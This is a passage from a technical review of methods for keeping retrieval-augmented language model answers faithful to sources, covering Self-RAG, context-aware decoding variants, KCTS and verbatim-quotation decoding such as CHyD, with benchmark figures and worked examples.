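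Asai and colleagues checked GPT-4's labels by grading 20 examples of each token type. Their labels matched GPT-4's on 95 percent of the retrieval and relevance examples, 90 percent of the support examples and 80 percent of the usefulness examples. With 20 examples, 90 percent is 18 matches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 97 percent.

They then tested the critic on GPT-4 labels that it had not seen in training. It matched 93.8 percent of the retrieval labels, 93.5 percent of the support labels, 80.2 percent of the relevance labels and 73.5 percent of the usefulness labels. Only two of the four token types exceed 90 percent, although the paper's main text says that "most" do. In many of the usefulness errors, the critic confused a 4 with a 5, which matters little. A smaller critic built on another model, FLAN-3B, did about as well on relevance and usefulness but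 matched only 73.1 percent of the support labels, so accuracy in judging support seems to depend heavily on the model used.

If GPT-4 agrees with a person on 90 percent of support labels, the critic agrees with GPT-4 on 93.5 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated, then both agreements hold for about 84 percent of labels. This rough figure is probably a better guide to the quality of the training labels than 93.5 percent.

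An overall accuracy rate also doesn't show which mistakes the critic makes. If it grades 1,000 sentences, 900 supported and 100 unsupported, 93.5 percent accuracy means 65 mistakes. If 50 of those are on unsupported sentences, the critic has approved half of the sentences that a user most needs to know about. The paper gives one accuracy figure for each token type, so readers can't tell how often the critic approves a sentence it should reject.

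The generator's own grades matter most to a user. Asai and colleagues had people check these grades on 50 samples from the PopQA and biography results. Annotators judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the evidence was enough to verify it, and then whether the model's relevance and support grades were right. They found the grades "mostly aligned" with their own assessments. The answers were often plausible and supported, more so for PopQA's short facts than for biographies, but this result excludes answers that the model itself had graded as irrelevant or unsupported.

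Correct grades don't guarantee a supported answer. The last two sentences of the biography of Sergei Bodrov had no support grade, and the annotators marked the existing grades as correct but the biography as only partially supported.

A sentence can get a low grade and still appear in the final answer. In a biography of the Indian singer G. Venugopal, the model was given a passage stating that he has sung in more than 300 films. It changed this to over 300 songs in films in three languages, and correctly graded its sentence as partially supported. The answer that the program ranked first still included that sentence.

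Another example, which the paper presents as a success, seems to contain two grading mistakes. Asked when Sunday became the seventh day of the week, the model answered that the Roman emperor Constantine made Sunday a day of rest in AD 321. It quoted his decree, including the words "let the magistrates and people residing in cities rest", and graded the sentence "fully supported". The passage, as printed in the paper, mentions the decree but does not contain this quotation, which the model presumably remembered from training. The model also gave the grade "fully supported" to its next sentence, which claimed that the decree made Sunday the seventh day of the week. The passage for that sentence mentions only the adoption of a day of rest and the continued use of another kind of week alongside the seven-day one.

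A check for verbatim spans would catch the remembered quotation, but Self-RAG has no such check. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that it "can still generate outputs that are not fully supported by the citations", and hope that the grades and citations will help users find the errors. The support grade is probably best used this way, as a hint about which sentences to check first.

### How well the model decides when to search

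In *Self-Routing RAG*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared retrieved passages with passages the model writes from its own memory, and tested whether Self-RAG can tell which questions need retrieval.

Self-RAG did well on a lenient test, since its decisions to skip the search did no harm in 91.7 percent of cases on average across PopQA, TriviaQA, PubHealth and ARC-Challenge. A more demanding test was whether it could identify the questions for which a search gives strictly better material. Wu and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher retrieval score to a question that searching helps than to one that it doesn't. Random guessing yields 0.5. Self-RAG averaged 0.497, ranging from 0.438 on PubHealth to 0.557 on ARC-Challenge.

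The Retrieve token can still be useful, because it learned to separate requests such as "write a poem" from questions of fact. But all four of these tests consist of factual or scientific questions, and within such a set its score has almost no relation to whether a search will help. This supports Islam and colleagues' objection to Self-RAG's Retrieve labels. The task is hard, though, and even Wu and colleagues' own system reached only 0.570.

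That system, called SR-RAG, first has the model write several different passages from memory for each training question. It compares these with retrieved passages by how probable each makes the correct answer, and labels the question with the better source. To choose a source for a new question, the system combines the model's own prediction with the labels of the 30 most similar training questions. If the model's memory looks like the better source, the model writes a short passage from memory and then answers from it.

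Wu and colleagues compared SR-RAG with a more conventional system that also chooses whether to search, using the same threshold of 0.2 that Self-RAG used for most tasks. The conventional system, built on the chat version of Llama 2 7B, searched for 86 percent of the questions and answered 59.7 percent correctly, almost exactly the same as when it always searched. SR-RAG searched for 64 percent and answered 64.8 percent correctly. On PubHealth, SR-RAG searched for only 40 percent of the claims and got 73.0 percent right, against 68.9 percent when it had to search every time. On PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects, it still searched for 96 percent of the questions.

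Asai and colleagues had seen a similar difference when they raised Self-RAG's threshold so that it searched less often. Accuracy fell less on PubHealth than on PopQA.

Searching less often saves time, but when SR-RAG answers from a passage that the model wrote itself, the answer may agree perfectly with that passage and still have no outside source. Someone who needs to verify answers should probably set Self-RAG's threshold to zero, as its developers did for ASQA, despite the extra searches.

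### What the checking costs

Self-RAG uses more computation than ordinary RAG because it may search before every sentence, writes several candidates for each sentence it keeps, and adds reflection tokens to each candidate.

Suppose an answer has six sentences of 25 tokens each, and each passage has 130 tokens. An ordinary RAG system searches once, reads five passages and writes 150 tokens. Self-RAG with its default settings writes up to 55 candidate sentences. It also writes three grading tokens for each candidate and a Retrieve token before each continuation.

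| | Ordinary RAG | Self-RAG, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 1 | 11 |
| Passage tokens read | 650 | 7,150 |
| Tokens written in total | 150 | about 1,550 |
| Tokens written one after another | 150 | about 174 |

The number of searches is 11 because the program keeps two partial answers after the first round, and each can need its own search. The last two rows differ so much because the model can write all the candidates in a round at the same time. On idle hardware, the writing might take only slightly longer, though the user also has to wait for the searches. On a busy server, where other users need the same processors, the tenfold increase in written tokens matters more. A one-sentence answer takes much less computation, since it needs one search and five candidates and the model reads each passage once.

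Some of the published scores were measured without live searching. For ASQA, Asai and colleagues used five passages per question that came with the benchmark, so that all systems worked from the same material. Training the models took four Nvidia A100 processors with 80 GB of memory each, and the finished models ran on one or two smaller processors with 24 GB. These requirements are modest, but moving Self-RAG to a newer model means repeating the training.

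Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured the delay in *Speculative RAG*. In their system, a small model drafts several answers in parallel, each from a different subset of the passages, and a larger model picks the best. They timed it against Self-RAG and ordinary RAG on 100 random questions from each of five datasets, processing one question at a time to imitate real use. Speculative RAG averaged 1.93 seconds on TriviaQA and 1.17 seconds on PubHealth, and Self-RAG was slower on all five datasets. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to reflection tokens, which make Self-RAG's answers longer, and to the work of choosing among passages.

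These are waiting times, not amounts of computation. Speculative RAG ran five copies of its drafting model in parallel on most of the datasets, and ten on another, in addition to the larger model. A developer with a single processor would see different times.

Search time also limits how often any such system can retrieve. Wu and colleagues found that, with small batches of questions, the delay rose in proportion to the share of questions that triggered a search. Self-RAG can work on five passages at once, but an agent that plans its own searches can't write its second query until it has read the results of the first. Each additional search therefore adds to the wait, even on idle hardware.

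### Self-RAG as a baseline

Wang and colleagues also retrained Self-RAG on Mistral 7B, a newer model than Llama 2, and compared its accuracy with that of other systems. They used four of the original tasks plus MuSiQue and HotpotQA, two sets of questions that require facts from several documents. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Mixtral 8x7B is a much larger model from the same company as Mistral 7B. The version of Speculative RAG in the table uses 7-billion-parameter models for both drafting and checking.

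| Test | Ordinary RAG, Mistral-Instruct 7B | Self-RAG, Mistral 7B | Ordinary RAG, Mixtral-Instruct 8x7B | Speculative RAG, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 67.1 | 64.8 | 73.9 | 73.9 |
| PopQA | 42.2 | 52.7 | 53.7 | 56.8 |
| PubHealth | 42.2 | 72.4 | 63.6 | 75.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 47.7 | 74.9 | 78.4 | 76.2 |
| MuSiQue | 18.0 | 21.7 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| HotpotQA | not reported | 27.2 | 43.6 | 47.6 |

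Self-RAG beat ordinary RAG with a model of the same size on four of the five tests where both have scores. But the larger model, with no special training for retrieval, beat Self-RAG on every test except PubHealth. Developers who care mainly about correct answers may therefore find it easier to use a stronger general model than to train a weaker one to grade its own output.

Changing Self-RAG's underlying model had mixed results. Compared with the original 7B version, its score rose from 67.3 to 74.9 on ARC-Challenge, stayed the same on PubHealth, and fell by about two points each on TriviaQA and PopQA.

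Self-RAG did worst relative to the other systems on HotpotQA, where it scored 16 points below ordinary RAG with the larger model. A typical question is when the singer of Radiohead was born, which requires finding out who the singer is and then looking up his date of birth. Self-RAG is poorly suited to such questions because it bases each candidate answer on one passage. Speculative RAG gives each draft several passages on different topics, which probably explains part of its lead.

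However, Wang and colleagues left out the biographies and ASQA, saying they were interested in reasoning over passages rather than citing evidence. Wu and colleagues also used only short-answer tasks. Both comparisons therefore omit citation quality, where Self-RAG had its largest advantage in 2023. They show that newer methods find the right answer more often or faster, but not that these methods give readers better evidence for it.

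### Other systems with the same name

Developers also use the name "Self-RAG" for systems that share the idea but not the training. The results above are for the trained models and may not hold for these other systems.

Code for the trained method has to read token probabilities. For example, the code in LlamaIndex, a library for connecting language models to documents, runs the model once for each paragraph, reads the log-probabilities of the relevance and support tokens, and turns them into a score for that paragraph. It needs a model whose vocabulary contains these tokens and software that gives access to their probabilities.

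A tutorial on the developer Fareed Khan's website describes a different system under the heading "Self-RAG". In this system, a model decides whether to retrieve, then labels each document as relevant or not, supported or not, and useful or not. A short Python program uses the labels to keep or drop each document, and the model answers from the documents that remain. The tutorial recommends this system when a developer wants a record of why each document was kept, and advises against it when searches usually return good documents, because the labelling wastes time.

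A strong general-purpose model may well judge documents better than a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. But with plain labels, a barely relevant document counts as much as a perfect one. More importantly, the program uses the document labels before the model writes its final answer, so they don't cover the answer itself. In the valve example, this system could correctly keep the manual's sentence about the 40-bar limit and then answer that the seal fails above 40 bar. The trained method would at least grade that answer against the manual before choosing it.

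## Decoding that favours the source without forbidding anything

Self-RAG requires a specially trained model. Two other methods from 2023 work with an ordinary model and change only how a program turns the model's scores into words. Context-aware decoding (CAD) compares the scores the model gives with and without the source. Knowledge-constrained tree search (KCTS) adds a small classifier and searches for continuations that the classifier rates as consistent with the source. Both are soft constraints, like Self-RAG's segment score, but they act on single tokens rather than whole sentences.

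### Subtracting what the model would have written anyway

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, gave LLaMA, an early Meta model, a document stating that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Asked how many World Cups Argentina had won, the model still answered "Two", partly because its training data was out of date. CAD is their remedy. It runs the model twice for every token, once with the source in the prompt and once without it, and combines the two scores:

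new score = (1 + a) × score with source − a × score without source

The number a sets the strength of the adjustment, and a = 0 gives ordinary decoding. CAD multiplies each token's probability by (p with source / p without source)ᵃ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The adjustment favours tokens that the source made more probable and penalises those it made less probable.

Suppose a technician asks when the valve manual was last revised. The manual gives 2022, but the model remembers an edition from 2018. With a = 0.5, the scores are:

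| | "2022" | "2018" |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the manual | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Score without the manual | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Adjusted score | 2.75 | 2.25 |

The adjusted score for "2022" is 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.75, and for "2018" it is 1.5 × 2.5 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 2.25. Ordinary greedy decoding would write "2018" even with the manual in the prompt, while CAD writes "2022". Any strength above 0.25 would change the choice here. But if these are the only two candidates, CAD raises the probability of "2022" only from 38 to 62 percent, so a program that samples would still write "2018" in 38 percent of answers.

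### The results from 2023

Shi and colleagues tested CAD on questions whose source contradicts what a model has learned. In one set, NQ-Swap, a program replaced the correct answer in each passage with another name, and a model scores only if it gives that false answer. CAD raised the score of the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA from 9.6 to 37.7 percent. The gain was much smaller for the 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5, a Google model trained to follow instructions, which rose from 73.0 to 77.1 percent. On the original passages, FLAN-T5's score fell from 85.5 to 82.5 percent. Shi and colleagues attributed the drop to the questions' presence in its training data.

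The models also summarized news articles. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the larger LLaMA's score for factual consistency rose from 76.8 to 87.8, and its overlap with human-written summaries rose from 25.8 to 31.8. Neither measure tests fluency directly.

These summaries came from random sampling, which may have left more errors for CAD to fix. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, repeated the comparison with greedy decoding and a newer model, Llama 3 70B. In their tests, CAD slightly lowered the consistency of summaries on the same news collection, from 91.4 to 91.0, but improved summaries of meetings, from 76.7 to 83.9.

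### Why a fixed strength does harm

CAD can spoil an answer when the source and the model's memory agree, because it favours tokens that the source makes more probable, whether or not they answer the question. Suppose the manual gives a limit of 40 bar and the model had already learned that figure, so "40" scores 5.0 with or without the manual. The word "valve" appears often in the manual, so it scores 3.5 with the manual and 0 without it. Ordinary decoding correctly picks "40". With a = 0.5, CAD leaves "40" at 5.0 but raises "valve" to 1.5 × 3.5 = 5.25, so it picks "valve".

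Wang and colleagues saw a similar result when they asked Llama 3 70B how many steps the CN Tower has. With CAD, the model wrote about a man mentioned in the passage who had climbed the stairs in record time.

To measure the damage, they built a question set called NQ-Synth. They had Llama 3 70B answer each question from memory and then edited the passage to agree with its answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the passage. CoCoA is a later method that Khandelwal and colleagues tested on the same data.

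| Decoding | Passage contradicts memory (NQ-Swap) | Passage agrees with memory (NQ-Synth) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 51.6 | 88.2 |
| CAD | 79.6 | 64.0 |
| AdaCAD | 62.8 | 86.4 |
| CoCoA | 80.8 | 86.6 |

CAD gained 28 points when the passage contradicted the model and lost 24 when the two agreed. It reordered the model's top 20 tokens about equally in both cases, even though there was nothing to correct when they agreed.

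Poor retrieval also causes problems. *Relevance-aware Multi-context Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-augmented Visual Question Answering* (2026) found that, on questions about images, contrastive decoding with a fixed strength beat most earlier decoding methods when retrieval was good but performed much worse as retrieval quality fell.

### Setting the strength at each token

AdaCAD keeps CAD's formula but calculates a new strength for every token. The strength is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the probabilities with the source (P) and without it (Q):

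a = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

M is the average of P and Q, and the sums run over the vocabulary. The divergence is 0 if the two runs give identical probabilities and 1 if they have no possible token in common.

In the example with "40" and "valve", the strength is about 0.08, so "valve" reaches only 3.8 and AdaCAD correctly keeps "40". In the example with the revision date, the strength is about 0.10, below the 0.25 needed to change the answer, so AdaCAD wrongly keeps "2018". In the table, AdaCAD likewise avoids nearly all of CAD's losses on NQ-Synth but achieves less than half of CAD's gain on NQ-Swap.

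CAD still scores lower than AdaCAD when its strength is tuned separately for each set of questions. With Llama 3 8B, tuned CAD averaged 59.2 percent on five sets, compared with 62.6 percent for AdaCAD. For long texts, Wang and colleagues set a minimum strength of 0.3 for AdaCAD, because the opening words tend to be generic and the two runs hardly differ there.

Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*, mix the two runs instead of subtracting one from the other:

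log q(v) = (1 − λ) log p(v without source) + λ log p(v with source) + constant

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on three signals. The first is the Rényi divergence, another measure of how far the two runs disagree, set to be sensitive to improbable tokens. The second is how much the source reduces the model's uncertainty. The third is the gap in probability between the top two tokens with the source present. According to the paper, strong disagreement and a confident prediction when the source is present should push λ towards 1.

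CoCoA has the best combined results in the table, but the published formulas don't explain them well. A mix of two runs can't prefer "2022" to "2018" if both runs prefer "2018", so CoCoA would get the revision date wrong at any weight. The formula for λ, as printed, also lowers the weight of the source as disagreement rises, the opposite of what the paper describes. This seems unlikely to raise the NQ-Swap score from 51.6 to 80.8, so the code behind the results may differ from the equations.

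### Tests from 2026

Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, tested CAD, AdaCAD and CoCoA on newer models, including Llama 3.1. They asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, with a passage that named Michael Gambon. Without them, the model answered correctly whether or not it had the passage, but all three methods changed the answer to Richard Harris, the first actor. This is probably because the passage could add little to Gambon's score, since the model already knew his name, while its mention of the first actor made Harris more likely.

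The paper's own method, NWCAD, mostly chooses between the two runs instead of combining them. It uses the run without the source if that run is confident and the two nearly agree. Otherwise, it uses the run with the source if that is confident enough, and falls back on a method such as CoCoA if not. The fallback handled only 1 to 2 percent of tokens, and removing it barely changed the results in a small test. This suggests that choosing the right run matters more than blending the two well.

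But trusting the run without the source means answering from memory. In one of Tao and Agrawal's examples, the question was when the United States normalized relations with China, and the passage mentioned only an announcement in 1978. NWCAD kept the model's remembered answer, January 1, 1979. The date is correct, but the passage doesn't support it, so it doesn't help a reader who needs a sourced answer.

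Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accept or Repair*, compared these approaches on six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. "Counterfactual" passages contradict what is generally true, unlike "ordinary" ones. The last column shows the total number of tokens the model processes, relative to ordinary sampling.

| Method | Score on counterfactual passages | Score on ordinary passages | Tokens processed |
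|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 | 1.00 |
| Instruction to use only the passage | 62.5 | 74.6 | 1.03 |
| CAD | 68.1 | 72.6 | 1.18 |
| AdaCAD | 63.4 | 74.8 | 1.18 |
| NWCAD | 60.6 | 74.8 | 1.18 |
| Accept-or-Repair | 72.8 | 77.0 | 1.71 |

CAD still helps when a passage contradicts the model and does some harm when it doesn't. AdaCAD does only slightly better than a plain instruction, which needs no access to the model's scores. CAD's second run increases the token count by only 18 percent because its prompt leaves out the passage, but the model must make two predictions for each token it writes.

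Lee and colleagues propose Accept-or-Repair, which uses CAD only where an answer seems to need it. The model first answers normally, and a program keeps the answer if its words appear together in the passage. If they don't, the model tries again with CAD and then, if necessary, with a related method. When the passage favors a different answer from the one the model gives without it, the program rejects any new answer that repeats the model's own. On ordinary passages, the procedure spoiled only 4 of 24,639 correct answers.

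The program's check is crude, though. One question asked how many games in a row the University of Connecticut's women's basketball team had won. The model correctly answered 111, and CAD changed this to "two". The passage says that the team has "the two longest winning streaks", so the check would also have accepted "two" if the model had given it first. If no attempt passes, the program returns an answer that failed the check.

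None of this shows how the methods would affect the strongest commercial models, because the methods need the score of every candidate token and companies that sell access to models often don't provide it. Tao and Agrawal could test GPT-5.2 only with ordinary decoding. As with Self-RAG, using a stronger model may also be simpler. On five sets of questions that call for long answers, Khandelwal and colleagues found that CoCoA raised Llama 3.1 70B's average faithfulness from 75.9 to 79.5, while GPT-4o scored 82.3 without any such method.

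### Training a classifier to notice where a text goes wrong

CAD never checks whether the source supports a text. In *KCTS* (2023), Choi, Fang and colleagues train a classifier to do this and use its score f to choose words. They look for a text y that maximizes

p(y | x) × f(y, k)

where x is the request, k is the source and f is the estimated probability that the source supports the text.

But a decoder needs this estimate before the text is complete. An earlier method cut finished texts at random points and gave each piece the label of the whole text. This can train a classifier on wrong labels, because a text with an error in its last word may be faithful up to that point. Choi and colleagues instead label each token. Every token before the first unsupported one gets a 1, and that token and all later ones get a 0. If the valve sentence reads "Keep the valve closed above 60 bar", the labels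 change from 1 to 0 at "60".

Marking such points by hand would be slow, so they made faulty examples automatically in two ways:

- They paired a response with an unrelated source and labelled all its tokens 0.
- They cut a faithful response at a random point, swapped in an unrelated source and had a language model finish the text. They used a setting that makes improbable words more likely, and labelled only the new part 0.

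For summaries, they used only the second kind. The classifier has about 0.2 percent as many weights as the language model, and a program can switch it off without changing the model.

### Looking ahead before choosing a word

KCTS uses the classifier in a Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. Each branch of the tree is a possible continuation of the text. To choose one token, the program repeats four steps:

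1. It follows the most promising branch from the current text to the end of the explored part of the tree.
2. It adds the model's most probable next tokens there as new branches.
3. The classifier scores the partial text that the program has reached.
4. The program uses this score to update the average of every branch on the path.

In the first step, the program picks the token with the highest value of

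average classifier score + c × p × √N / (1 + n)

Here p is the probability the language model gives the token, n is how many times the search has tried that token, N is how many times it has visited the token's parent, and c sets how strongly the search favours tokens it has rarely tried. Suppose the text so far is "Do not open the valve above". The model gives "60" a probability of 0.5 and "40" a probability of 0.3. After eight visits, the search has tried "60" five times, with an average score of 0.2, and "40" three times, with an average of 0.9. If c is 1, "60" has a value of 0.44 and "40" has a value of 1.11, so the search explores "40" next. After a fixed number of repetitions, the program writes the token it has tried most often and starts again from there.

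The search can avoid a word that looks harmless but tends to lead to unsupported text, which a mask that checks one token at a time can't do. To see how much this adds, Choi and colleagues also tested a simpler version, knowledge weighted decoding, which multiplies the probabilities of the top tokens by the classifier's scores and never looks further ahead. They used Flan-T5 XL, a model with 3 billion parameters, on conversations about Wikipedia topics and on news summaries. A separate automatic evaluator gave these scores:

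| Measure | Model alone | Weighted decoding | KCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations: agreement with source | 75.7 | 87.9 | 91.8 |
| Conversations: naturalness | 71.7 | 70.3 | 62.3 |
| Summaries: agreement with source | 86.0 | 96.6 | 96.0 |
| Summaries: fluency | 89.9 | 91.6 | 90.2 |

Most of the gain comes from the classifier. In conversations, the search raises agreement with the source by 4 points but lowers naturalness by 8, and it adds nothing for summaries. Human raters, however, found the conversations more fluent with KCTS than with the model alone (2.92 against 2.64 on a three-point scale), and also more in agreement with the source (2.37 against 1.95). There were only three raters, and two of them had co-written the paper.

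KCTS takes far more computation than CAD. Each repetition takes one pass through the language model and one through the classifier. With 50 repetitions per token, a 150-token answer would need 7,500 passes through each, whereas CAD would need 300 through the language model and none through a classifier. Choi and colleagues found that searching only at the start of an answer avoids much of this computation. With the search limited to the first five tokens, agreement in conversations still reached 85.9.

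These figures are from 2023, and neither Tao and Agrawal nor Lee and colleagues include KCTS in their comparisons. All the conversations came with the correct source passage, so the results don't show what happens when a search system returns the wrong one.

### Where a preference is enough

Like any soft constraint, CAD can't guarantee agreement with a source. Even under greedy decoding, the model still outputs "2018" whenever the adjustment is too small. A larger a makes this rarer but does more damage where source and memory agree. KCTS depends on a classifier that can be wrong, and its search for high scores will also find texts that the classifier overrates. KCTS also considers only the language model's most probable tokens, so if none of them fits the source, it still has to pick one. Signé and colleagues object that the output of CAD and its successors, like that of ordinary RAG, can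 contain what looks like a quotation from the manual but isn't one.

Masks that allow only verbatim text solve that problem but are of little use for summaries. One article in Shi and colleagues' tests reports the death of an Irish actor named Lally. It calls him a household name for his role in *Glenroe* and says he later starred in *Ballykissangel*. Ordinary decoding produced a "Westminister actor" who died aged 82, details the article doesn't give. With CAD, the model wrote that Lally, "best known for Glenroe and Ballykissangel", had died in hospital on Tuesday. A verbatim mask would have blocked this reasonable one-sentence summary because "best known for" is not in the article.

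Meeting summaries are probably the best case for soft methods. A useful summary has to condense what several speakers said, so the transcript may contain no sentence to copy. When a summary had to cover a minor topic from a long transcript, AdaCAD raised Llama 3 70B's factual consistency from 61.2 to 75.8. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) handles summaries and questions more directly by adding to the scores of tokens that the source supports. It also leaves the model free to use its own words, and the reader still has to check them.

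## Forcing quotations to be verbatim with CHyD and CopyGen

Applying a verbatim mask only inside quotations leaves the model free to summarize elsewhere. Signé and colleagues took this approach in Constrained Hybrid Decoding (CHyD), a system for aircraft maintenance published in September 2026. Nearly all of its quotations were exact copies, but the answers did not always improve. CopyGen, which followed in October 2026, focuses on when to start copying and especially when to stop, which CHyD leaves to the model.

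### Two earlier ways to mix copying and free writing

CHyD takes its answer format from *SEMQA* (Schuster, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023), where models were asked to write answers that combine quoted facts with their own connecting words. The model puts each quotation in square brackets, together with the number of its source. As examples, human writers composed 4,009 such answers to 1,376 questions, using a tool that copied text straight from the sources.

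In a user study, people who rated answers from PaLM 2, a Google model, spent less than half as much time per word on answers with marked quotations as on answers with ordinary citations. They also rated the answers with marked quotations higher for correctness, though slightly lower for fluency.

However, the model generates the words inside the brackets the same way as its other words, so it can misquote. Signé and colleagues give an example from a source about changes to the rules for hiring air traffic controllers. The source describes a test "open to anyone irrespective of experience", but a model using the SEMQA format put "anyone in the general public" in brackets. If people check marked quotations faster partly because they trust the marks, an invented quotation in brackets may be more harmful than an ordinary false sentence.

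NEST, described by Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest Neighbor Speculative Decoding for LLM Generation and Attribution*, does copy real text, largely to save time. At each step, a program compares the model's internal state with its state at every position in the retrieved passages. It finds the most similar positions and raises the probability of the tokens that follow them. If the match is strong enough, it proposes the whole stretch of text that comes next, and the model checks the stretch in one go. Each copied token passes with the probability

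min(1, p(token) / (γ × p(most probable token)))

where γ is 0.05 in the main experiments. If the most probable token has a probability of 50 percent, a copied token therefore needs only 2.5 percent to be sure of passing. NEST made the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model 1.8 times as fast. Depending on the model, the settings and the task, between 33 and 96 percent of the tokens in its answers came from the source collection. But nothing makes NEST copy the words that matter. Asked how many planes had flown in breach of safety rules, it answered 11 instead of 117, and the one part of the number it had copied was a single digit.

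### How CHyD copies

In CHyD, an opening bracket switches the model from free writing to quotation mode, and a closing bracket switches it back. In quotation mode, a program masks every token except the closing bracket and those that continue an exact copy of the source.

The program finds the permitted tokens with a suffix tree. A suffix is the part of a text from some point to its end. If each word and the full stop count as one token, "The valve must not be opened above 40 bar." has ten suffixes, from the whole sentence down to the full stop alone. A suffix tree stores every suffix of a text as a path from a common root, and suffixes that start with the same words share the first part of their path. Every continuous stretch of the source is the beginning of some suffix, so the program can start at the root and follow the words quoted so far. The branches from there are the permitted next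 words. If the manual also contains "The valve is red.", the path for "The valve" splits into "must" and "is".

Suppose the manual contains only the pressure warning, and a technician asks whether the valve may be opened above 40 bar. The model begins its answer with "The valve may" and then opens a quotation:

| Answer so far | Tokens the mask permits | Token the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| The valve may | all | [ |
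| The valve may [ | any token in the manual, or ] | be |
| The valve may [be | opened, or ] | opened |
| The valve may [be opened | above, or ] | above |
| The valve may [be opened above | 40, or ] | 40 |
| The valve may [be opened above 40 | bar, or ] | bar |
| The valve may [be opened above 40 bar | the full stop, or ] | ] |

The program worked correctly at every step but still produced the clipped quotation, because a quotation can begin anywhere, including just after "must not".

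The mask blocks a wrong number inside the brackets, so the model can't write "60" there. But if the model closes the bracket after "above", it can write anything next, and the answer may read "The valve may [be opened above] 60 bar".

Two quotations in a row can join text from different passages or skip a word, even though a single quotation can't. For example, "[The valve must] [be opened above 40 bar]" contains two exact copies, but a technician would read them together as an instruction to open the valve. Adjacent quotations are common in this format. An example answer in SEMQA's data puts the name of a riding competition and the words "tournament series" in separate, adjacent brackets.

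The model can't end its answer in the middle of a quotation. If the quotation reaches the end of a passage, the program closes the bracket itself. The program also accepts a closing bracket with a full stop or comma attached, because many models have single tokens for these combinations.

### How many quotations were exact

Signé and colleagues tested CHyD with Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo and Qwen3 4B, on four sets of questions:

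- MedMCQA has medical exam questions with very short sources, of about five tokens on average.
- MESAQA has medical questions that call for an answer in the model's own words, with sources of about 830 tokens.
- QuoteSum is the set of questions that came with SEMQA.
- SEMAeroSQuAD has questions about aircraft and space flight. The team took them from SQuAD 2.0, an existing collection, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 write a sentence around each reference answer.

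For the comparison with SEMQA, the same three models wrote bracketed quotations without a mask. The table shows averages over the four sets. "Exact match" is the share of answers whose quoted text is identical to the reference quotation, and "overlap" gives partial credit for shared words.

| Model | Method | Verbatim quotations (%) | Exact match (%) | Overlap (%) | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
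| Llama 3.1 8B | NEST | 96.4 | 4.0 | 23.9 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SEMQA | 84.0 | 20.1 | 37.4 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CHyD | 100.0 | 21.4 | 36.8 | 2.8 |
| Mistral Nemo | NEST | 91.3 | 9.5 | 28.9 | 4.6 |
| Mistral Nemo | SEMQA | 63.9 | 24.1 | 47.5 | 1.6 |
| Mistral Nemo | CHyD | 98.5 | 28.4 | 47.3 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | NEST | 99.0 | 5.3 | 22.7 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | SEMQA | 87.1 | 32.8 | 51.6 | 1.3 |
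| Qwen3 4B | CHyD | 100.0 | 32.6 | 49.2 | 2.9 |

Between 98.1 and 100 percent of CHyD's quotations matched the source verbatim, depending on the dataset. SEMQA's lowest share was 37.1 percent, for Mistral Nemo on MESAQA.

This measure is not enough by itself, because a system that quoted only the word "the" would score 100 percent. NEST's copied spans were nearly always verbatim, but they were often pieces such as "be" or "of experience". In the example about air traffic controllers, NEST gave the correct answer, "anyone", but copied only other words from the source.

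### Why a few quotations still failed

If the mask works, CHyD should never misquote. Signé and colleagues trace the remaining failures to the way models divide text into tokens. The program checks for a token that is only an opening bracket, but some vocabularies also contain tokens that join a bracket to the letters after it, such as "[S". If the model starts a quotation of "Suez" with that token, the program doesn't detect the quotation and the model continues generating text without constraint.

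Readers can't tell which quotations escaped the mask, since all of them have the same brackets. With Mistral Nemo on MedMCQA, about one quotation in 50 escaped. Signé and colleagues suggest adding special tokens for the start and end of a quotation and training the model to use them. A simpler precaution would be to search the source for every bracketed text once the answer is complete, although the program would then need a rule for handling faulty answers.

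A model can also fail to open a bracket and state a pressure limit in its own words where it should have quoted the manual. CHyD's guarantee covers only text inside the brackets, so anyone using it for maintenance instructions would need a separate rule that certain facts, such as limits and torque values, may appear only in brackets.

### Whether the answers got better

With CHyD, exact match rose by 4.3 points for Mistral Nemo and 1.3 for Llama 3.1, and fell by 0.2 for Qwen3. Partial overlap fell slightly for all three. The paper's summary that the method "improves exact answer correctness" is therefore true for only two of the three models.

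Most of the improvement also came from MedMCQA, where Mistral Nemo's exact match rose from 30.9 to 41.5 percent. The sources in this set are about five tokens long, so it is a poor test of finding the right sentence in a manual. The aircraft questions are a better test, especially in a version that gave the model four irrelevant passages along with the right one. In that version, Llama 3.1 gained one point and Qwen3 stayed level, but Mistral Nemo's exact match fell from 29.9 to 26.0 percent and its overlap from 51.6 to 39.0.

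The losses may occur because the mask can force a model to use words it assigns low probability, or to close the bracket too early. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which masks made models worse at certain tasks. But the effect on the rest of the answer seems small. CHyD's answers overlapped with the reference answers about as much as SEMQA's did, although no people rated them.

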